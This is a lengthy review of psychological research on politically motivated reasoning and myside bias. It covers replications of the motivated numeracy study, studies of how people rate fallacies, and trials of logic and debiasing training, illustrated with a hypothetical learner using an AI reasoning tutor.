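The most direct evidence against the sophistication effect comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which repeated the motivated numeracy experiment with 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as Kahan and colleagues had recruited. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants gave their position on the topic, answered nine numeracy questions and then read a table with the same numbers as in the original experiment. The table compared cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and the researchers randomly varied which answer was correct.

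Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate participants were also more accurate, but the political gap did not grow with numeracy. The estimate for this interaction was β = 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.04, where 0 means the gap is the same size at every level of numeracy.

One unit on the model's numeracy scale raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points when the result was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. Suppose that people at one level of numeracy correctly read 50% of welcome tables and 41% of unwelcome ones. People one unit higher would correctly read about 61% and 52%, so the gap would still be nine points. In the original experiment, by contrast, numeracy had helped people much more with welcome data than with unwelcome data.

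Pennycook and Rand were right that skill helps on both sides, but in this study it did not make people more even-handed. If skill with fallacies works the same way, Ruth might go from rejecting three of ten flawed arguments for her own side and five of ten for the other to rejecting five and seven. She would judge both sides better but still favour her own by two arguments in ten.

On gun control, the original topic, the result pointed in the opposite direction to Kahan's. Among people in the lower half for numeracy, those who saw a welcome result were 19 points more accurate than those who saw an unwelcome one. In the upper half, the gap was only 2 points. But only about 470 people saw each topic, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Only taxation produced results like Kahan's, and the difference was not significant there either.

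Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. People were about 6 points more accurate when the result agreed with those beliefs, and politics made a separate difference of about 8 points. Numeracy did not strengthen either effect. This fits poorly with Kahan's account, and it also does not support Tappin and colleagues' earlier finding that more able people are more influenced by their prior beliefs.

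### The wider replication record

Other researchers had already tried to repeat the motivated numeracy experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, by Nurse and Grant in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. These totals depend partly on how each study is classified. Stagnaro and colleagues class a replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants as mixed, while Yu and Opfer list it as a failure. Stagnaro and colleagues also count an experiment by Ballarini and Sloman as a failure, although Pennycook and Rand had earlier cited it as evidence that analytic thinking increases polarisation.

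Kahan and Peters, two of the original researchers, replied in 2017 that the replications might have failed because of their samples. They argued that testing this effect requires a large group that represents ordinary Americans, and that many replications had used small groups of whoever was available online. The concern is reasonable, because people who sign up for paid online studies may not be typical partisans.

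Stagnaro and colleagues largely answered this objection about the sample in their 2023 study. They recruited participants from AmeriSpeak, a panel of households selected at random from across the country, rather than relying on volunteers. They also consulted one of the original researchers, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. Kahan and Peters could still argue that the effect exists on some topics or at some times, but they can no longer blame the sample for this result.

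Some of the other failures to find that numeracy increases political bias are less informative. Shortly before the 2020 election, Maguire and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans tables about skin cream and COVID-19, including the effects of masks, lockdowns and vaccines. They found no evidence that numeracy increased bias, but Republicans and Democrats did about equally well on every table, so there was no political gap for numeracy to widen. More numerate people were also no better than others at reading the COVID-19 tables, which suggests that the test did not detect much skill.

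People's existing beliefs seemed to matter much more. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When it showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants read it correctly. When it showed the opposite, 91% got it wrong. Neither political party had a stake in the answer, but most people thought they already knew it.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* supports the distinction between accuracy and even-handedness. More numerate people made smaller errors when judging evidence, but their attitudes biased those errors towards their own side as much as other people's did. The paper also notes that both accounts could be right, since people may use their numerical skill to correct their mistakes in some situations and to defend their beliefs in others. The failed replications leave this possibility open, but nobody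 has yet identified the situations in which skill reliably makes people more biased.

On balance, there is good evidence that people read data more accurately when it suits their politics, although Maguire and colleagues found that this does not happen on every divisive topic. There is only weak evidence that numeracy widens this gap in accuracy. Most independent replications have not clearly found the effect, and in the one with the best sample, numeracy made no difference to the gap.

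That does not rule out every version of the sophistication effect. Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge, and a test of numeracy cannot show whether political knowledge makes people more one-sided. Several other researchers have found that sophisticated people are more divided over whether a piece of evidence is valid, though the objection about prior beliefs applies to many of those experiments.

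### Making the numbers easier to read

If people rely on their politics because the numbers are hard to interpret, making the numbers easier should reduce the gap. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,978 people in the United Kingdom. Some participants read a made-up study about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. Others read about a skin cream. Everyone tried the problem once, then again with help.

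The researchers measured political outlook with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers support for tradition and strict authority, and compared people with especially high and especially low scores. High scorers tended to do better when the table showed that the prayer room rules had increased extremism, and low scorers when it showed a decrease.

In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of how to work out the answer. For one version of the table, it stated that support for extremism had grown in 181 of the 242 towns with more generous rules (75%) and in 87 of the 104 other towns (84%). Participants only had to compare the two percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the political gap shrank only slightly, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

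In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages in the table itself. This time, the gap shrank considerably:

| Participants and result | Correct at first | Correct with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, welcome result | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| High scorers, unwelcome result | 31.1% | 62.2% |
| Low scorers, welcome result | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| Low scorers, unwelcome result | 46.9% | 73.5% |

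Among high scorers, the gap fell from 33 points to 2, because twice as many people now read the unwelcome result correctly. Low scorers became more accurate on both results, and their gap fell only from 19 points to 13. These percentages are rough because they come from 171 people. Gustafsson and colleagues also had no control group that tried the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since participants in the first experiment also had a second try and their gap barely changed.

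The explanation in the first experiment contained the same percentages, so people apparently did not read it carefully enough to use them. This fits Pennycook and Rand's view that people make mistakes because they put in too little effort. It also fits a form of motivated reasoning in which people believe what they like until the evidence becomes too clear to deny. Gustafsson and colleagues favour something close to the second view.

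Neither experiment showed that numeracy widened the political gap, but numeracy helped less when the topic was political. In the first experiment, highly numerate people solved 88.5% of the skin cream problems but only 68.3% of the political ones, which were about prayer rooms. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both. Highly numerate people seem to have used less of their skill on the political problem, whichever answer was correct.

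Making the numbers easier does not always reduce bias. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which simpler numbers made people more accurate but had little effect on the political gap. Similarly, Yu and Opfer raised accuracy from 43% to 56% by showing the data on number lines, but found no sign that this reduced political bias. The number lines helped as much with the skin cream problem as with the gun control one. People who saw them first were also somewhat better at reading an ordinary table afterwards, so they may have learned something from the number lines.

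## The view that one-sidedness is separate from skill

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak think that people's one-sidedness, or myside bias, has very little to do with how well they reason. If so, skill neither strengthens nor cures the bias. This fits Stagnaro and colleagues' finding that more numerate Americans read tables more accurately but favoured their own side just as much as less numerate ones did.

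In *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Stanovich recalls that in his and West's early studies, people who showed one bias tended to show others, and more intelligent people showed less of almost all of them. These biases included overconfidence and framing effects, in which people change their answer because of the question's wording. People's scores on myside bias, however, had almost no connection with their intelligence or their other biases, which Stanovich and West had not expected.

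### Writing arguments for and against

One way to measure myside bias is to ask people for arguments on both sides of an issue and count them. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, gave 112 undergraduates this task on three issues. One was whether students should pay the full $12,000 a year that their education cost, when they were paying about $3,500. Toplak and Stanovich asked the students to write as much as they could, both for and against. On all three issues the students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the more able students were just as biased as the rest.

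*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports a similar task with 20 high school students, in experiments that appear to date from the 1980s. The students gave an average of 3.45 own-side arguments and 0.73 opposing-side arguments. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more own-side arguments (r = .53) but no more opposing-side arguments (r = −.18, not significant). Perkins concludes that the more intelligent students were somewhat more biased, which is closer to Kahan's view than to Stanovich's.

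The gap between the number of arguments people write for their own side and the number they write against it can reflect fluency as well as bias. Someone who writes four arguments for their own side and one against has a gap of three. Someone twice as fluent who writes eight and two has a gap of six, although both devote 80% of their arguments to their own side. Fluency alone does not explain Perkins's result, since fluent students should have written more on both sides. But the result comes from only 20 students, so the true correlation between intelligence and opposing-side arguments could be anywhere from about −.58 to .29.

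### Rating arguments of known quality

Stanovich and West also asked people to grade other people's arguments. According to *Myside bias*, an online description of the test, participants first say whether they think abortion should be legal, in a question hidden among others. They then grade four paragraphs. One contains four arguments for legal abortion, one contains four against, and the other two each contain two for and two against. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally good, so a fair grader should give the two one-sided paragraphs similar grades. A participant's bias score is their grade for the one-sided paragraph supporting their view minus their grade for the one-sided paragraph against it.

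In three experiments with more than 1,200 participants in total, people clearly favoured their own side. They also preferred one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones. Neither tendency was weaker among more able participants.

A score based on two grades is noisy, and noise can hide a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation between ability and bias is −.30, but only 30% of the variation in bias scores and 80% of the variation in ability scores reflects real differences between people. The researchers would observe a correlation of −.30 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about −.15. A correlation that small would be easy to miss in a class of 50 students, but much harder to miss among 1,200.

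Another of their experiments avoids the problem because it does not need a bias score for each person. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* reports that Stanovich and West told some American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They told other students the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer. In the first group, 78.4% thought the United States should ban the German car, but only 51.4% of the second group thought Germany should ban the Explorer. This 27-point gap was no smaller among students of above-average intelligence.

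Stanovich and West made eight related comparisons with 1,484 students in *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007). They looked at biases that come from people's own circumstances, such as smokers' reluctance to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful. They again found very little evidence that cognitive ability reduced the bias.

All these studies used university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general public. This makes any effect of ability harder to detect. Stagnaro and colleagues avoided this limitation by sampling ordinary American households.

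### Why ability might not help

Intelligence does help people set their beliefs aside when told to. In one standard task, participants must assume that everything people smoke is good for their health and that people smoke cigarettes, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for their health. It does, and more intelligent people are better at seeing this. But participants in this task are told to ignore what they know about the world, whereas people grading paragraphs about abortion get no such warning. So intelligent people may be able to judge both sides fairly but not notice that they need to.

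A warning may not be enough, however. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told their students to be objective, but the most knowledgeable ones still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Perhaps "be objective" is too vague to act on, and a specific instruction such as "assume that this premise is true" is easier to follow.

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, put more weight on the kind of belief involved. They ask the reader to imagine a planet just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. Most people would accept this at once, but they would argue if told that the planet's inhabitants considered left-handed people morally inferior. Stanovich and Toplak call beliefs of the second kind convictions, which people hold with emotional commitment and as part of who they are. Evidence can settle how much the United States spends on health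 care, but it cannot settle in the same way whether the country spends too much, so a belief about the second question more easily becomes a conviction.

On this account, how one-sidedly people reason about a topic depends more on the strength of their conviction than on their general ability. In Stanovich and West's grading experiments, the strength and content of people's opinions predicted their bias. *Informal reasoning with and without the Internet*, a thesis from Georgia Tech, found that strength of opinion and previous exposure to the issue best predicted how people performed when generating arguments. People who are very biased on one topic are not especially likely to be biased on another, but some topics reliably produce more bias than others.

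The account would be circular if researchers called a belief a conviction only because people defended it stubbornly. Stanovich and West avoided this by measuring the strength of people's opinions before the task. But this does not show that strong opinions cause the bias, because people may also know more about the topics they care about.

Stanovich accepts that people may use earlier evidence to judge new evidence. He objects only when they judge it by a conviction that the earlier evidence does not support.

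### The puzzle of open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking ought to be the opposite of myside bias. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks how far people agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Stanovich and Toplak found that higher scores on their version were associated with better performance on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking. For 17 of those parts, the scores improved on predictions made from cognitive ability alone.

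Yet people who endorse open-minded thinking show about as much myside bias as others when they write and rate arguments. In 2016, Kahan and Corbin even found that liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. Stenhouse and colleagues later did not reproduce that result, but they also found no sign that open-minded thinkers were less biased.

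The questionnaire may be part of the problem. People who agree that beliefs should be revised in response to evidence may be thinking of minor beliefs, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that they would agree less readily if the statement named their vote in the last presidential election. Religious people may think of their faith when they read the word "belief", and in one study replacing it with "opinion" weakened the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief from −.42 to −.20. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who first described actively open-minded thinking, suggests that people sincerely accept its standards and follow them on most topics, but make exceptions where they feel strongly.

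### Evidence that one-sidedness can fall

Some evidence suggests that one-sidedness and reasoning skill are less separate than this view implies. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo list studies in which people who value open-minded thinking evaluate arguments more accurately, believe less fake news and make better forecasts. Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, though, rather than even-handedness.

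In Toplak and Stanovich's own study, which is harder to dismiss, students further into their degrees were less biased, even after the researchers allowed for age and cognitive ability. This may mean that university teaches students to consider the other side. But the study compared different students at one point in time, so the more one-sided students may instead have dropped out.

Perkins tested teaching more directly. In a four-week course, 37 high school students practised, among other things, thinking of reasons against their own position. Their opposing-side arguments rose from an average of 1.2 to 2.3, while their own-side arguments rose from 2.6 to 3.0, which was not a significant change. Two of the classes differed in measured intelligence but improved by about the same amount. In a separate two-semester debate class of 33 students, own-side arguments rose from an average of 2.7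 to 3.7, but opposing-side arguments stayed at 0.5, although the teachers had stressed both.

These results fit the idea that one-sidedness is separate from ability, but they count against the idea that teaching cannot change it. They are rather weak evidence about fair judgement, because Perkins did not randomly assign students to courses and the test closely resembled what the four-week course had taught. A student can also list good arguments for the other side without giving them any weight.

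### Bias that people approve of

The explanations so far assume that people would want to correct their bias if they noticed it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that this is sometimes false.

In one experiment, 1,070 people in the United States read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping. The studies used similar methods, but one found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers, while the other found no difference. Some participants read only about the methods and aims, and others also learned the results. Participants who learned that the first study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 among those who did not know the results. For the study that found no difference, the two groups' ratings were almost the same. Prior belief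 is unlikely to explain this pattern, since people in a pilot survey had, if anything, expected a racial difference.

The researchers then asked participants how much their views on whether it was disrespectful to judge people's tipping by race had influenced their evaluation. Among participants who read about the study that found a racial difference, those who knew the result reported more influence (4.24 out of 7) than those who did not (3.59). Most participants (74%) said this consideration had influenced them by the right amount.

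In another experiment with 700 people, those who did not accept the finding of a racial difference did not show the usual bias blind spot. They thought concern about respect had affected them about as much as it had affected other participants.

People with opposing moral concerns behaved similarly. Another 800 participants read about a study of drugs that delay puberty in teenagers with gender dysphoria. Those who worried more that teenagers might regret treatment were less likely to accept a result favourable to the drugs, and those who worried more that teenagers might go without treatment were less likely to accept an unfavourable one. More than three quarters said they had given each concern the right weight.

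The effect on the ratings of the tipping study was small, and the questions named the moral concern, which may have suggested an explanation to participants. But such a suggestion would not easily explain why people reported more influence in the condition where their ratings had fallen. Cusimano and Lombrozo do not claim that people always notice their moral biases, and participants were less willing to admit to wishful thinking.

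Someone who approves of their bias may not change when a teacher points it out. If a tutor shows Ruth that she accepted the personal attack on Thompson and rejected the one on Reed, she may agree but reply that protecting the wetland matters more than treating a developer fairly. It can be reasonable for Ruth to demand more evidence before supporting the plan when a mistake would do more harm, but the harm at stake doesn't affect whether Thompson's arrest is a good reason to reject her proposal.

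A tutor may therefore need to show learners how to judge both sides by the same standard and also persuade them that doing so is worthwhile. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that affirming the value of impartiality might reduce bias, but they knew of no one who had tried it.

### What the three views predict for a tutor

Suppose Ruth takes a general course on fallacies from an AI reasoning tutor. As in the earlier examples, she starts by rejecting three out of ten flawed arguments for her own side and five out of ten flawed arguments for the opposing side. The figures below are invented to show the pattern each view predicts.

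| View | Neutral exercises | Flawed own-side arguments rejected | Flawed opposing-side arguments rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill strengthens motivated reasoning | Better | 3 | 8 | Grows from 2 to 5 |
| Skill improves judgement on both sides | Better | 7 | 8 | Shrinks from 2 to 1 |
| One-sidedness is separate from skill | Better | 5 | 7 | Stays at 2 |

The middle row shows a hopeful version of Pennycook and Rand's view, but the view itself requires only that Ruth improve on both sides. If she did and the gap stayed the same, the result would fit Stanovich's view equally well. Stanovich's view also does not predict what would happen if the tutor had Ruth practise criticising her own side, as Perkins's students did.

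All three views predict better scores on neutral exercises, so those scores cannot show whether a tutor has made learners more even-handed. Testing Stanovich's prediction also requires a large trial, because a small one could easily find no significant change in the gap even if the tutor had widened it.

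## What people do with lessons on fallacies and biases

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) tried something very like Ruth's two letters on a large scale. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, they asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies about five disputed policies: legalising cannabis, legalising euthanasia, accepting genetically modified food, restricting immigration and expanding nuclear power.

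Each policy had five fallacious arguments for it and five against. Each side had one ad hominem, one appeal to nature (something is good because it is natural), one appeal to ignorance (a claim is true because nobody has disproved it), one circular argument and one slippery slope (a small step will lead to disaster). For example, one argument for legalising cannabis was that opponents invent horror stories about mild drugs, and the matching argument against was that supporters have too rosy a view of drugs.

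Participants rated how well justified each argument was, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). The researchers mixed in 20 strong arguments and told participants to be objective and consider only the quality of the justification. Even so, fallacious arguments for a participant's own side received an average rating of 2.63, compared with 1.98 for those supporting the opposing side. Most people thought both kinds were poor, but they were more lenient when they liked the conclusion.

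### Who is strict with their own side

Marin and colleagues scored participants' cognitive sophistication by combining four measures: scientific reasoning, the Cognitive Reflection Test, actively open-minded thinking and low reliance on intuition. People with higher scores gave lower ratings to fallacies that supported their own side (an average correlation of −.39) and slightly lower ratings to those that supported the opposing side (−.11). They were therefore more even-handed than other participants, the opposite of what the sophistication effect predicts.

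This pattern comes partly from the rating scale. Opposing-side fallacies averaged 1.98 and the lowest possible rating was 1, so even a perfect judge could rate them only about one point lower. Rejecting an argument for a conclusion one dislikes also takes little skill. If the opposing-side fallacies had been subtler, sophisticated people might have been better than others at spotting those too, which would have reduced the difference between the two correlations.

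The separate measures were not all related to the ratings in the same way. The table shows each measure's relation to the ratings, with age and the other measures held constant. A negative number means that people who scored higher on the measure rated the fallacies as worse.

| Measure | Own-side fallacies | Opposing-side fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −.26 | −.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.18 | −.17 |
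| Cognitive Reflection Test | −.13 | .04 (not significant) |
| Need for cognition | below .01 (not significant) | −.10 |
| Familiarity with argumentation | −.03 (not significant) | −.03 (not significant) |

People with a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoy hard thinking more, were harsher on the opposing side's fallacies but no harsher on their own side's, which is the pattern of selective application. The effect is small, but it fits Taber and Lodge's observation that people who put more effort into arguments use it mainly to attack the unwelcome ones.

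Actively open-minded thinkers were stricter with both sides by about the same amount. Marin and colleagues suggest that this explains why open-minded people show as much myside bias as anyone else, a puzzle Stanovich and Toplak described. The measured bias is the gap between the two sides, so an equal increase in strictness leaves it unchanged.

The row on familiarity is the most relevant to teaching. About a third of participants said they knew argumentation rules at least as well as someone who had taken a university course on them. Participants with more familiarity were slightly stricter with both sides (−.12 for own-side fallacies and −.10 for opposing-side ones), but this association almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for thinking styles and scientific reasoning. The results give no sign that people who have studied argumentation are more one-sided, and little sign that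 studying it helped them. However, participants judged their own familiarity, and people who choose such courses probably differ from those who don't.

Because the study had fallacies on both sides, it could show whether some people scrutinise the two sides less evenly than others. Nobody received a lesson, so the study could not show that one had caused this. It also could not separate good judges from people who are harsh about everything, because Marin and colleagues used the strong arguments only as filler. They point out that their instructions encouraged fairness, and the same abilities might do more harm where nothing reminds people to be impartial, as in Ruth's newspaper.

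### Why fallacy labels leave room for motive

The Finns found some fallacies much easier to reject than others. Ad hominem arguments averaged only 1.71, while appeals to ignorance averaged 2.61 and slippery slopes 2.67. Marin and colleagues suspect this is because a personal attack looks much the same on any topic, whereas the strength of the other two depends on what they are about.

Suppose Ruth argues that if the council approves Thompson's plan, other developers will apply to build on the remaining wetlands, the council will find it hard to refuse them, and in ten years the town will flood. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the flood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and her argument is a serious warning. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of the flood is 12.5%. Ruth and Thompson could agree on what a slippery slope fallacy is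 and still disagree about whether her argument is one, because they estimate these chances differently.

Most people seem to judge slippery slope arguments in roughly this way. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) describes earlier research in which whether people endorsed a slippery slope depended on how probable they thought the steps were, and on how far the first action and the final consequence seemed to belong to the same category. But people differ in how likely they generally think it is that one step will lead to the next. In four American samples, conservatives rated slippery slopes as more logical or more likely than liberals did, even when the arguments were about being late for work or breaking a diet. A test made up mainly of slippery slopes could therefore give conservatives lower scores for a reason that has little to do with favouring their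 own side.

Appeals to ignorance have the same difficulty. If there is a 50% chance that a new drug has a certain side effect, and a large trial with a 95% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the chance that the drug has the side effect falls to (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1), or about 5%, assuming that trials never give false alarms. If a tiny trial with only a 10% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 47%. "Nobody has found any evidence that it does" is a good argument after the large trial but a very poor one after the tiny trial. Marin and colleagues admit that one of their items, which said that the health risks of genetically modified food are unknown, was less clearly weak than they would have liked.

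An appeal to authority is similar, since it is reasonable to trust a hydrologist about floods but not a famous actor. In each case, the learner has to estimate something, such as a probability or the quality of a search, to decide whether the label applies. Someone who wants the argument to fail can choose a low estimate without breaking any rule they were taught.

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015), the philosophers Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci criticize fallacy lists in general with an argument they call the Fallacy Fork. If teachers define a fallacy strictly, as a form of argument that is always invalid, hardly anyone commits it in real life. For example, people rarely claim that a politician's arrest proves her plan is bad, only that it is a reason to doubt the plan. If teachers define the fallacy loosely enough to cover what people really say,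 the definition also covers many reasonable arguments, so the label no longer separates good arguments from bad ones. They conclude that no list of fallacy types can replace looking at the content and context of each argument.

This objection is strong against teaching fallacies as names to match with examples, but weaker against the way many argumentation theorists would teach them. Douglas Walton, for example, paired common types of argument with critical questions. For an appeal to expert opinion, a student asks whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether other experts agree and whether the claim rests on evidence. A student taught this way uses the name of a fallacy to decide what to check before judging the argument. Some arguments are also bad enough that the label does no harm. The Finns had little trouble with the ad hominem arguments, and the fault in both of Ruth's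 letters is plain once she asks whether the plan depends on the person's word.

Ruth can still ask the critical questions only about the letter against Reed. But she or a teacher can notice this more easily, because she will have written answers for that letter and not for the other.

If loose standards make motivated reasoning easier, people should be less biased when judging formal arguments, which are either valid or not. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation* gives some support to this idea. Its 138 participants judged both formal and informal arguments, and their myside bias was stronger on the informal ones. They still showed some bias on the formal ones, so strict rules don't fully prevent it.

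### Training in logic

The simplest way to test logic training is to teach students what validity is and then check whether they can recognise it in political arguments. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) did something close to this in the second of the three studies in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. They analysed answers from 1,489 volunteers, who first reviewed the basics of logic and judged four easy arguments, with immediate feedback. In one, the premises were that anyone who is pregnant is a woman and that Taylor is pregnant, and the conclusion was that Taylor is a woman.

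Participants then evaluated four political arguments in everyday language. In one, a judge named Wilson thinks that people may end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She regards a fetus as a person, and concludes that nobody may end its life. The argument is invalid because her first belief is only about living things that are not persons, so it doesn't rule out ending the life of a person. But someone who opposes abortion may miss the flaw because they agree with the conclusion.

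Even after the training, participants judged only 53% of the arguments correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They also remained biased. The more conservative they were, the more often they accepted unsound arguments for conservative conclusions and rejected sound arguments for liberal ones.

The second study shows only that a few minutes of logic training did not remove the bias, even when the test came straight afterwards. We can't tell whether the training backfired, because everyone in the study received it and nobody took a test beforehand. People in the first study, who had no training, judged 73% of the arguments correctly, but they were a different group of volunteers judging different arguments, which had a more obvious logical structure. Gampa and colleagues had sound and unsound arguments on both sides, so they could have detected all three kinds of backfire if they had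 included an untrained group.

Other researchers have compared people who had already studied logic with people who had not. Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues gave 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, 36 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some were neutral and others were about abortion. Skeptophilia's *The danger of myside bias* (2018) gives an example. The premises are that every fetus is a human being and that some human beings should be protected, and the conclusion is that fetuses are among those who should be protected. The argument is invalid because the human beings who should be protected might all be adults.

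Jarrett (2018), in *“My-side bias” makes it difficult for us to see the logic*, describes a study in which participants tended to accept invalid arguments for conclusions they agreed with and reject valid arguments for conclusions they disliked. The bias was modest overall but greater among people with experience or training in logic. The researchers were unsure why, but thought the training might have made people more confident in accepting arguments for their own views. This is the most direct evidence that knowing logic is associated with more one-sided judgement.

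In a similar study in Argentina, by contrast, students with more training in logic were less biased. *Ideología y razonamiento* tested 247 school and university students in Córdoba on arguments about abortion and the age of criminal responsibility.

It isn't clear how to interpret this conflict, because the arguments, the countries and probably the courses differed. Neither group of researchers assigned participants to study logic, and people who enjoy winning arguments may be more likely to sign up. Both groups could detect a difference in how evenly people judged the two sides, but they could not tell whether a logic course had caused it.

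Experiments that teach logic have had more encouraging results, though on a less heated subject. They usually measure belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, this argument is valid but odd: if John is hungry then he has eaten too much, John is hungry, therefore he has eaten too much. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. In one, telling people to consider whether the conclusion necessarily followed did not help. A fuller explanation of how arguments work, with more stress on necessity, reduced belief bias but did not eliminate it. In another, people who received instruction and then practised with immediate feedback became more likely to accept valid arguments and less likely to accept invalid ones.

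That last result is evidence against general distrust, at least in logic exercises, because people who had simply become more suspicious would have rejected more of both. But people have no stake in questions like whether John has eaten too much. The experiments show that people can learn to set aside what they believe, but not whether they will do so when they also care about the answer.

People may need someone to tell them when to apply their reasoning skills. Drummond and Fischhoff, in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, ran three experiments on whether people evaluate scientific evidence more fairly after an exercise that brings their scientific reasoning skills to mind. The exercise reduced myside bias only when the researchers also told participants to apply those skills to the evidence. This fits Stanovich and West's suggestion that able people can often put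 their beliefs aside but do not realise that they should. It also gives teachers some reason to hope that people apply the skills selectively partly because they don't think to use them, which is easier to correct than unwillingness.

### Training people to notice their own biases

Yudkowsky worried that people who learn about biases will see them only in others. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested lessons that dealt with this directly. The researchers randomly assigned 278 people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both covered the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. They also covered confirmation bias (looking for and interpreting evidence in a way that supports the idea one is testing) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and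 overlook their situation.

The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, they rated how biased they had been and then found out whether they were right. They also practised on more problems and received feedback.

The researchers measured each bias before the lesson, immediately after it and eight weeks later. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, the two biases most relevant here fell.

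| Bias and lesson | Immediately after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot, game | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bias blind spot, video | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These effects are large for such short lessons, especially the effect of the game. Some of the fall may have come from taking the tests repeatedly, because there was no group without a lesson for comparison. Practice can't explain why the game worked better than the video, since both groups took the same number of tests, but lesson length might, since players spent about twice as long on theirs. In a second experiment, which tested 269 people on three other biases, improvements lasted for 12 weeks.

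Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose from 35 to 69 among people who watched the video, but only from 36 to 59 among those who played the game. Yet the game reduced people's biases more. A teacher who checked only whether students could name the biases would have wrongly chosen the video. The same could easily happen with fallacies, because exams often test only whether students can name them.

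The smaller blind spot is a good sign, but a limited one. Participants had just learned that people wrongly think themselves less biased than others, so they knew how a well-informed person would describe themselves. The effect lasted eight weeks, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Pronin and Kugler (2007) had found something similar in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*. People usually look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where it seldom shows. After participants were taught that unconscious processes influence judgement, they stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. In both cases, people changed how they rated themselves, which is little evidence of how they would judge two letters about a wetland.

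The measures of confirmation bias also did not involve politics or any other cause that people were likely to care about. In one type of problem, the game taught players to test whether honey was the reason a cake had turned out well by leaving out the honey and keeping everything else the same, instead of making another cake with honey. This is a useful lesson in testing ideas, but players did not risk losing friends over the answer. The experiments could not detect any of the three kinds of backfire, because they did not include arguments for and against people's own side or measure distrust of good arguments.

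### Outside the laboratory

The usual objection to bias training is that people use it only when they know they are being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the same detective game to graduate business students in France. In one of their ordinary classes, the students also had to decide whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day or withdraw. Nobody told them that the exercise was connected to the game.

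The researchers modelled the exercise on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which the racing team's engine had failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph showed the races without a failure. A student who compared the two could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold, but one who had already decided to race might never compare them.

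Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. The average time between the game and the exercise was 18 days. The students' written reasons suggested that those who had played it made better decisions because they relied less on arguments for racing.

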